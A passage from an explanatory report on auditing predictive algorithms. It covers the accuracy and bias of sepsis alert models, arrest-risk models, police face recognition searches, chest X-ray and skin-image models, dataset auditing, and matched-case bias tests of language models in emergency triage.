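The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the tool catches in advance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. The study therefore excluded the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan that began within that hour and without a blood count. Catching 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning of at most 42% of all cases.

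Two features of the study could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it left out cases that doctors never recognised or treated. Staff could also see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the tests and drugs that the definition required. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after version 2 arrived, which makes a large effect from these extra orders less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

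### Which definition, and which scores to count

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, retrained version 2 on its own records and ran it on 198,494 encounters without showing staff the scores. The researchers then evaluated the same scores against three definitions.

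| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The highest and lowest AUROCs come from the same model and patients, yet they differ almost as much as the AUROCs from Michigan and MetroHealth. Published AUROCs are therefore hard to compare unless the studies defined sepsis the same way.

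A model's measured accuracy also depends on which patients the evaluation includes. About two-thirds of the encounters at Mass General Brigham were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and very few of them had sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Much of the overall figure therefore reflects the easier task of distinguishing septic patients from people well enough to go home, whereas a doctor on a ward needs the model to distinguish them from other inpatients.

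Evaluators can also choose whether to assess the model by patient or by individual prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays five days gets about 480 of them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. They used the standard version 2 of the model, without local retraining.

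The patient-level analysis used one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. For each hour of the stay, the prediction-level analysis took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

| | One score per patient | Repeated predictions |
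|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

The patient-level method does not count false alerts that a septic patient triggered more than eight hours before onset. Short stays also improve the model's measured performance under this method. Half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm. The median stay for patients with sepsis was almost seven days.

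The 0.62 also needs some caution because Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. That average doesn't measure whether the model correctly assigns higher risk to patients soon after they arrive, when most sepsis begins. Other prediction-level analyses found higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.85 in the four health systems with a 12-hour window and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour window. But those hospitals had retrained the model, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

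The patient-level figure helps staff decide whom to put on a watchlist, while the prediction-level figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when an alert arrives. In the four health systems, staff would have handled 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the workload but can hide useful warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts.

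### Errors by age and race

Wong and colleagues also audited subgroups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The AUROC varied with each group's rate of sepsis, and they found no major departure from this pattern that suggested bias against a particular group. But they compared AUROCs and typical scores, which don't show how many cases a hospital would miss in each group at the threshold it uses.

Tuttle and colleagues did report errors at a fixed threshold, and the largest differences were by age.

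| Patients | Had sepsis | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | 0.87 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32% | 0.75 |
| Black | 1.9% | 60% | 6% | 0.89 |
| White | 3.9% | 63% | 15% | 0.84 |

The model ranked younger patients more accurately than older ones, but it missed almost two-thirds of the younger patients' sepsis cases. An auditor who looked only at AUROCs would have concluded that the model performed worse for older patients. Sensitivity was similar for Black and White patients, but among patients without sepsis, White patients were about two and a half times as likely as Black patients to trigger an alert. The groups' different rates of sepsis may explain some of this gap, as different base rates did in the COMPAS dispute. Some groups also had few sepsis cases, with 54 among patients under 34 and 77 among Black patients.

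Unequal testing may also affect these audits. They count sepsis only in patients who had a culture, and Black patients in Boston and Ann Arbor were slightly less likely than similar White patients to have a blood culture.

### Other Epic models and Duke's Sepsis Watch

Tools other than sepsis alerts have also had disappointing results in outside tests. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 external validation studies of Epic's models published up to August 2025, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

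| Model | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | about 0.62 |

On average, the Deterioration Index, which RWJBarnabas uses to alert its rapid response teams, performed almost exactly as advertised. But its AUROC ranged from 0.63 in one group of COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one hospital. For every model, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well a model will perform at a particular hospital. The true averages may be lower, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

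A model that is less accurate than its vendor reported may still help patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that accuracy at two children's emergency departments fell short of the vendor's figures. After the alert began, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline. The death rate fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 cases) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance. The study compared periods before and after the alert began, so other changes in care may have contributed.

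Sepsis Watch is a better example of a model that transferred well. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built it using records from October 2014 to December 2015 and has used it since 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, despite the COVID-19 pandemic. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, an earlier version of the study, reports similar performance for Black and White patients at each site.

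The setting probably helped, because the study covered only emergency departments and the first 36 hours of each encounter. Epic's version 2 also did best in the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, with a prediction-level AUROC of 0.90 there, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Results still differed widely between the Ohio sites despite their high AUROCs. With thresholds chosen so that 20% of alerts were right, Sepsis Watch would have caught 76% of cases at the largest department but only 27% at the one where its AUROC was highest. Many of the researchers worked at Duke. They tested the model on old records, so the study can't show whether it would improve care in Ohio.

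A successful alert can also make later tests harder to interpret. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns that Sepsis Watch may lead doctors to treat patients who then never develop sepsis. If the treatment prevented sepsis, the records will show a correct alert as a false alarm, and a new version of the model trained on those records may learn to ignore similar patients. This is another feedback loop, in which successful treatment keeps sepsis cases out of the records, just as patrols that deter crime keep crimes out of police records.

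### Arrest predictions for people born later

Models that predict arrest can become outdated as crime and policing change. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, studied 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to those born in the mid-1990s. One model used standard risk factors such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty. Another could use 35 inputs, including more detail about families and neighbourhoods.

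Both models were well calibrated for the older group but overestimated risk for the younger one. The simpler model's predictions for the younger group were 89% too high (the observed arrest rate was 0.53 times the predicted rate), and the larger model's were 56% too high. The simpler model would predict a risk of about 30% for a younger person whose real risk was 16%. A court that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 25% would jail that person, even though their real risk was well below the threshold.

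The problem was much less visible in AUROC, which measures only ranking. For the larger model, AUROC fell from 0.730 to 0.712. Sampson (2026), one of the researchers, argues in an interview that the actual probability of harm is what ultimately matters.

The simpler model's predictions were too high in all three racial and ethnic groups, by between 67% and 122%. Adding arrests at ages 17 and 18 to the inputs reduced the error, but predictions for later years were still 35% to 67% too high. Comparing races within the younger group would not have revealed that the predictions were too high for everyone. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had already warned in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that a model could be well calibrated for one generation and poorly calibrated for the next.

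Lowering everyone's score by the same amount would not fully fix the models, because the risk factors had changed too. Having a single parent was a much stronger predictor of arrest in the younger group. Having an immigrant parent or other caregiver was associated with a lower risk in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. When the researchers trained a new model on the younger group, on average only 53% of the people it placed in the top quarter of risk were also in the older model's top quarter. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since the younger group was only part of a small sample.

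An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the fall in arrests, the label the models predicted, about equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing. The models therefore overestimated crime as well as arrests, but the study can't show by how much. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion, made almost no difference to the results.

The study used a sample of the general population and models the researchers built, so its percentages don't apply directly to the tools courts use on defendants. But some of those tools have gone a long time without revision. Harvard University's *How social change brings bias to predictive models* notes that New York City used one from 2003 to 2020 to predict whether defendants would miss court. Old models can exaggerate risk, but one trained while arrests were falling could underestimate it when arrests rise again. Many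 of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed.

Montana and colleagues recommend updating models more often and giving recent records more weight. This is easier for hospitals, which usually learn within days whether a patient developed sepsis. To train a model on arrests between ages 17 and 24, a developer needs people who have already turned 25, so even a new model learns from people at least eight years older than the 17-year-olds it scores. A shorter prediction period reduces the delay, but the models still overestimated the younger group's risk when the researchers used each person's record from ages 17 to 21 to predict arrests only between 22 and 24.

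## Tests on labelled images: police face searches and medical scans

Researchers who test image software can often start with photographs or scans whose right answer they already know, such as who is in the picture or whether a lung has collapsed. They run the software on every image and count the errors separately by race, sex and age. Because they choose the images, they can include enough people from small groups and test rival products on the same images. Researchers who study sepsis alerts, by contrast, have to decide which patients had sepsis before they can count errors.

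Labels are more reliable for faces than for scans. Someone who photographs a volunteer twice knows that both pictures show the same person, but the label on a scan usually comes from a radiologist's report, which can introduce label bias.

### Checking one identity and searching a database

Face recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar any two faces are. Passport gates use it for verification, comparing a traveller with one photograph. Police mostly use it for identification, comparing a picture of an unknown person, called the probe, with every photograph in a database. The software returns the photographs that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people who are in the database, but also returns more strangers who resemble them.

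The size of the database matters as much as the threshold. If two different people score above the threshold with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a search among N photographs of other people returns at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N,

which is roughly N × f when that product is small. Software that confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons would do very well at a passport gate. In a database of a million photographs, it would return a false match in 63% of searches for someone who isn't there. Computer Weekly reports a real example from a 2023 British test of live cameras. With 1,000 photographs on the watchlist, the software falsely matched about one passer-by in 60,000, and with 10,000 photographs about one in 6,000.

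### Gender Shades and the American tests

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018), which made these gaps widely known, tested three commercial products that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test verification or identification. Software can misjudge a person's sex and still recognise them, so these figures don't measure errors in police searches, although people often cite them as evidence about those searches. The study's method has remained more useful than its figures, because the worst errors only became visible when the researchers combined skin type with sex.

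The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Results for database searches were more mixed. The most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups in false positives, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

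Descriptions of the current results seem to contradict each other. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the demographic gaps in top-ranked algorithms as very low. But *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites a Federation of American Scientists figure that the leading system in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times more often for West African women over 65 than for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

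Both descriptions can be true if the error rates are tiny. Suppose the software confuses two of the men once in ten million comparisons. With a ratio of 358, it would confuse two of the women once in about 28,000, which is still rare at a passport gate. But a search among a million photographs of such women would return about 36 false matches, while the same search among the men would usually return none. The importance of the gap therefore depends on the size and make-up of the database, and can't be judged from the ratio alone.

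### The British police database

British police search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database holds some 19 million photographs taken in police custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the search software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from acting agencies and some of them police cadets. It placed one custody-style picture of each volunteer among about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by race and sex.

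The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them. It also ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs it had left out of the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table shows sensitivity in the first kind of search and false positive rates in the second.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
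|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
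| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

News reports said the software wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as White women, a ratio that comes from the 0.80 column. This ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the rate for White women is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one search had produced a wrong match. The difference between the two rates, almost ten percentage points, is much more reliable. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls below five, but the difference grows to 57 points. An auditor who reported only the ratio might conclude that lowering the threshold had made the software fairer.

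At a threshold of 0.90, the software falsely matched nobody, but a gap in sensitivity between groups appeared instead. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

The Home Office said the software was biased only "in a limited set of circumstances". It also said that, at the setting police use, the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software finds 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps are large. The Home Office and the police have refused to say which threshold they use, but if the 99% figure comes from this test, police are using a setting with large racial gaps.

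A false match puts at risk someone in the database who resembles the person in the probe, usually someone of the same race and sex. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people who would be falsely matched if the probes had the same mix as arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the false top matches, although they made up about 1% of the arrests. Part of the excess arises because the test database held as many Black women as White men, which the real one almost certainly does not.

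The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images, which officers make, can affect who gets falsely matched more than the algorithm's bias does. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that ethnic minority people made up 24% of those officers selected for face checks on the street in South Wales in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population. Even unbiased software would therefore produce more false matches per head for ethnic minority people.

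### The dispute over the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the gap, but reversed the order a month later. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing internal documents, that forces had complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

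The stricter threshold may have removed mostly wrong leads or many correct ones, depending on the quality of the police photographs. If those photographs scored like the volunteers' pictures and the new threshold was no stricter than 0.90, the software would still have found about 92% of the people who were in the database. Only 14% of searches returned anyone, so at most about 15% could have been for someone in the database. At least 40 of every 100 searches would then have returned only wrong faces under the old setting. But a blurred picture from a shop camera also lowers the score of a true match, so the stricter threshold may have removed many more correct leads than the laboratory figures imply. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct.

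Ministers knew of the bias from October 2024, according to parliamentary answers recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear of it until late November 2025. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given its regular meetings with the Home Office and the police.

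The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and said that police could use it at settings with no significant difference between groups. In the test of the old software, the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85 were 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that threshold too small to be statistically significant. A test with a few hundred volunteers can fail to detect a gap of that size, so the Home Office's assurance is weaker than it sounds.

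Cognitec's software has also improved since version 5.5. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the company was selling version 5.9 by 2025, and NIST's tests of its algorithms show clear gains since 2018 for the groups with the most errors. Some of the gap in the British test therefore came from old software rather than a limit of the technology.

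In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. Earlier audits by the data regulator had found weaker compliance in searches of stored images than in live ones (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). The government has announced a law on the technology and a new independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards (Home Office, 2026, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*). A parliamentary committee opened an inquiry into police technology later in November.

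### Wrongful arrests and the failure to check

No government keeps a count of arrests that followed a false face match in the United States. Biometric Update gave the highest recent count in June 2026, when it described Robert Dillon of Florida as the fifteenth person wrongfully arrested this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* had documented at least nine cases by March. The true number is probably higher, because police rarely have to disclose that they used the software.

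Most of the people in the known cases are Black, though Dillon is white. The software's higher false match rates for Black people could explain this, but so could the choice of suspects to search for, the make-up of the databases, or less careful checking when the suspect is Black. Fifteen cases, without a count of the searches behind them, are not enough to distinguish these causes.

For a face search to lead to a wrongful arrest, the software has to return the wrong person and the police have to believe the match. The software's error is unavoidable when the suspect isn't in the database, because every face it returns is then wrong. The police's error is avoidable. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight arrests in which police had not checked alibis or other evidence.

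A photo line-up is a poor second check on a face-search match. The software has searched a large database for the person who looks most like the suspect, so a witness may easily pick the same wrong person.

British rules require a trained operator and an investigating officer to review every match and look for other evidence. The Home Office relies on these checks to keep the software's bias out of investigations. The inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But not every force logs its searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why.

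Careful checking of leads reduces the harm to everyone, but it leaves the ratio between groups unchanged unless officers are more careful with the groups that the software gets wrong most often. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black women and 1,000 White women who aren't in the database, at a threshold of 0.80. The laboratory's rates imply about 99 false leads for the Black women and one for the White women. If officers wrongly accept 5% of the false leads for each group, they will investigate about five innocent people from the searches for Black women and probably none from the searches for White women.

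Detroit has tried to address the second error. After three wrongful arrests and a 2024 legal settlement, the city's police adopted stricter rules, and searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a false match, but the fall doesn't show whether officers now properly check the results of the remaining searches.

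### Chest X-rays and the recovery of race

In medical scans, the most serious error is often a missed illness. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained standard models on three large public collections of chest X-rays. They counted how often each model returned "no finding" for a patient whose label recorded a disease. The models made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and those insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. The rates were even higher for some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

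If doctors used such a model to decide whose scan to read first, these patients would wait longest. But the size of the gap is open to dispute. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied that disease is more common and more severe in some groups in these collections than in others, which can by itself produce unequal error rates, as in the COMPAS dispute. The labels are also a weakness, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and those reports may miss more disease in some groups than in others.

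One possible explanation for such gaps is that a model uses race when it reads a scan, since models can recover race from medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) reports that models trained to identify race from chest X-rays had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on images from other hospitals. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but these factors predicted race much less accurately, with AUROCs of only 0.55 for body mass index and 0.61 for the mix of diseases. The models could still identify race after the researchers filtered out much of the detail in the images.

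Radiologists can't see what the models are detecting, so a doctor who reviews a model's answers can't tell when race has influenced one. But the finding doesn't prove that diagnostic models use race, because a model may contain the information without relying on it.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models diagnosing disease from X-rays, skin photographs and eye images used demographic information as a shortcut. Methods that reduce this reliance could close the gaps between groups on new images from the same hospital, with little loss of accuracy. On images from other hospitals, the models that had been fairest on the original hospital's images were often no longer the fairest. Models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer there.

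A hospital can't assume that a model its seller has already made "fair" will be fair to its own patients, because the correction may not transfer. Suppose a model misses 30% of ill patients in one group and 20% in another, and the developer lowers the first group's threshold until both figures are 20%. At a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, the uncorrected model might miss 25% of ill patients in each group. The same adjustment would then create a gap of about ten percentage points in the opposite direction, with more ill patients missed in the second group.

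### Shortcut learning

Using race to guess a diagnosis is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but does not reliably do so elsewhere. Some models have learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a model performs well on old scans, but the patients who most need it have not been treated yet and so have no drain. Other models have learned to rely on marks that a particular hospital prints on its X-rays.

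ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a collection of skin photographs from two clinics. One treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general practice for skin complaints. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic often put a ruler in the picture to track a mole's growth. A model could therefore score well by recognising the camera or the ruler.

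Suppose two clinics each supply 1,000 photographs of moles, and cancer is present in 60% of those from the first and 10% of those from the second. A model that recognised only which clinic's camera took each photograph would have an AUROC of 0.77. It would score the same on new photographs from those clinics, because the camera would still predict cancer. On photographs taken with patients' own phones, it would do no better than chance.

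### Auditing the data before training

Researchers usually found shortcuts like these by looking through images after a model had behaved oddly. G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the journal version of the paper followed in July 2026. G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or camera, two scores.

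1. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information H(Y) − H(Y | A), which is the uncertainty about the label Y minus what remains once the attribute A is known. The researchers adjust it for chance and put it on a scale where 1 means that the attribute gives the label away completely.
2. Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or record itself. The researchers train a model to predict the attribute, test it on data held out from training, and measure the mutual information between its predictions and the truth.

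An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high. In the two-clinic example, knowing the camera removes about 23% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis. But if the two cameras produced indistinguishable pictures, no model could use the camera as a shortcut.

Without a precaution, the second score could overstate how detectable age is. Older people have more skin cancer, so a model that had learned to recognise cancer could partly guess a patient's age from whether cancer is present. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate predictors on the malignant and the benign images. They skip this step when the inputs come before the outcome, as with measurements taken before a death in intensive care, because splitting the data by outcome would then create false associations. Among patients who died, for instance, those without wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease,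 even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the hospital as a whole.

The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, leaving out those with missing details.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
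| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The greatest risks came from the year and the original size of the picture, which probably indicate the camera or clinic. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions, but a model could still infer the original size. An audit limited to race, sex and age would have missed these attributes.

The utilities look small, so the researchers estimated how much harm a shortcut of that strength could do. They added an obvious artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real attributes, and trained models on the marked images. When they reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis in the test images, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a deliberate worst case, because at a real hospital the link is more likely to weaken or vanish than to reverse, and few real attributes are as easy to see as the mark.

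G-AUDIT also worked on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, the doctor's specialty was a more likely shortcut than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Relying on specialty could still harm women and Black patients, because all the obstetric patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value often reflects a decision by staff, and a model can learn from that decision instead of the illness.

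Earlier evidence suggests that the scores predict how trained models behave. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes the method's forerunner, compared such scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and found that the scores reliably identified artefacts almost invisible in the images.

The method can examine only attributes that someone has recorded, so it would detect the ruler only if the dataset noted which photographs contained one. It can't distinguish a shortcut from a real sign of disease, so a doctor has to judge whether age, for example, belongs in the prediction. It also assumes the labels are correct, so it wouldn't reveal that radiologists had missed disease in one group. The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour carries no information about the diagnosis in this collection. A model could still be much worse at recognising cancer on dark skin if it was trained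 on few examples.

### Poor photographs, operators and local equipment

A laboratory test measures software under the conditions the laboratory chose. The British volunteers' photographs were in focus, with both eyes open and visible, and the photographers retook many that failed to meet these standards. The inspectors found that police submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Older American results suggest that such differences can greatly affect accuracy. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99% accurate when the probe was a carefully posed photograph and the database held visa pictures. None exceeded 99% with unposed probes and pictures from airport-style kiosks.

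The photographs in the database can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images Police Scotland collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face matching. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 57 matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the national database, or 1.5%. The British test contained almost no poor images, so it can't show whether they widen the racial gap or only lower accuracy for everyone.

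The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test. Under the simple formula for independent comparisons, a false positive rate of 0.2% among 180,000 photographs would become about 19% among 19 million, and 2.7% would become 94%. The true increase could be smaller or larger because the mix of faces is different, but a threshold that looks safe in the laboratory may not be safe in the full database.

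Operators can improve the results or make them worse. The laboratory's staff marked the position of the eyes by hand in 28 pictures where the first search had given odd results, which a hurried officer might not do. The test also left out the people who review the matches, so it can't show whether they reject false matches equally well in every group. Tests on scans have the same limit, because a radiologist may overrule a model's answer or accept it too readily.

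NIST also warns that results in use may differ from its test results because of the type of camera and the surroundings. Hospitals use different scanners and print different marks on their X-rays, so the images at each new site can differ from those a model was trained on (distribution shift).

Threshold settings don't transfer between products either. Essex Police said they would set their live cameras' threshold at 0.6 or above to treat groups equally. But that figure came from a test of the software used in London, and Essex used another company's product, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, so 0.6 may be strict on one and lax on another. By March 2026, the force had paused its cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks. That month, the National Physical Laboratory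 published a test of the product Essex had bought.

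## Matched-case experiments on language models and on clinicians

An auditor can test a language model for bias without knowing the right answer to any case. In a matched-case test, the auditor gives the model two case notes that are identical except for one detail, such as the patient's race, and compares its answers. Different base rates of illness can explain a difference in a subgroup audit, but not in a matched-case test, because both notes describe the same patient.

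A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give two different answers to the same note. The auditor therefore uses many cases, repeats each one, and counts the pairs in which the answers differ. If the changed detail had no effect, each version would get the higher urgency level in about half of those pairs. Suppose the levels differ in 80 pairs out of 1,000. A split of 40 to 40 would look like noise, while a split of 65 to 15 would be strong evidence that the detail affected the answers.

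### Emergency cases with 32 patient backgrounds

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from the researchers' institution, reports that they repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six per model for each version of a case.

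The models sometimes changed their recommendations even when the clinical details stayed the same. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the comparison group. They were about six to seven times as likely to recommend a mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. A needless psychiatric assessment can delay treatment for the problem that brought the patient in.

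The direction of the bias can vary with the model and the task, so a developer can't correct every model with the same adjustment. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women.

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) instead asked two models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write 36,000 American patient cases covering 18 conditions, and compared the patients' race and sex with published disease statistics. For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. It was 15 points too high with the older GPT-4, so the newer models, which reason before answering, were no better.

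This study suggests how a patient's race could affect a diagnosis. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the model cited links between diseases and groups when it chose a patient's background. But the study isn't a matched-case test, and it doesn't show that the models would treat two real patients differently. A model that described the most typical patient every time would also misstate each group's share of patients. If 60% of people with a disease were women, it would always describe a woman and overstate their share by 40 points.

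### Twenty teams of language models

Developers have begun to combine copies of a language model into teams, hoping that discussion will remove individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also removes bias. Each team worked in three steps.

1. Five copies of a model separately read a case and chose a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent), along with tests and treatment.
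2. In two rounds of discussion, each copy read some of the others' answers and could revise its own.
3. The model then read the five final answers and made the team's decision.

The researchers built 20 teams by combining each of five models with four arrangements that set which team members read which answers. Each team assessed 120 real emergency cases three times, with the patient described as White in one version of each case and Black in another. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black versions more urgent on average. In the other three, the averages were equal.

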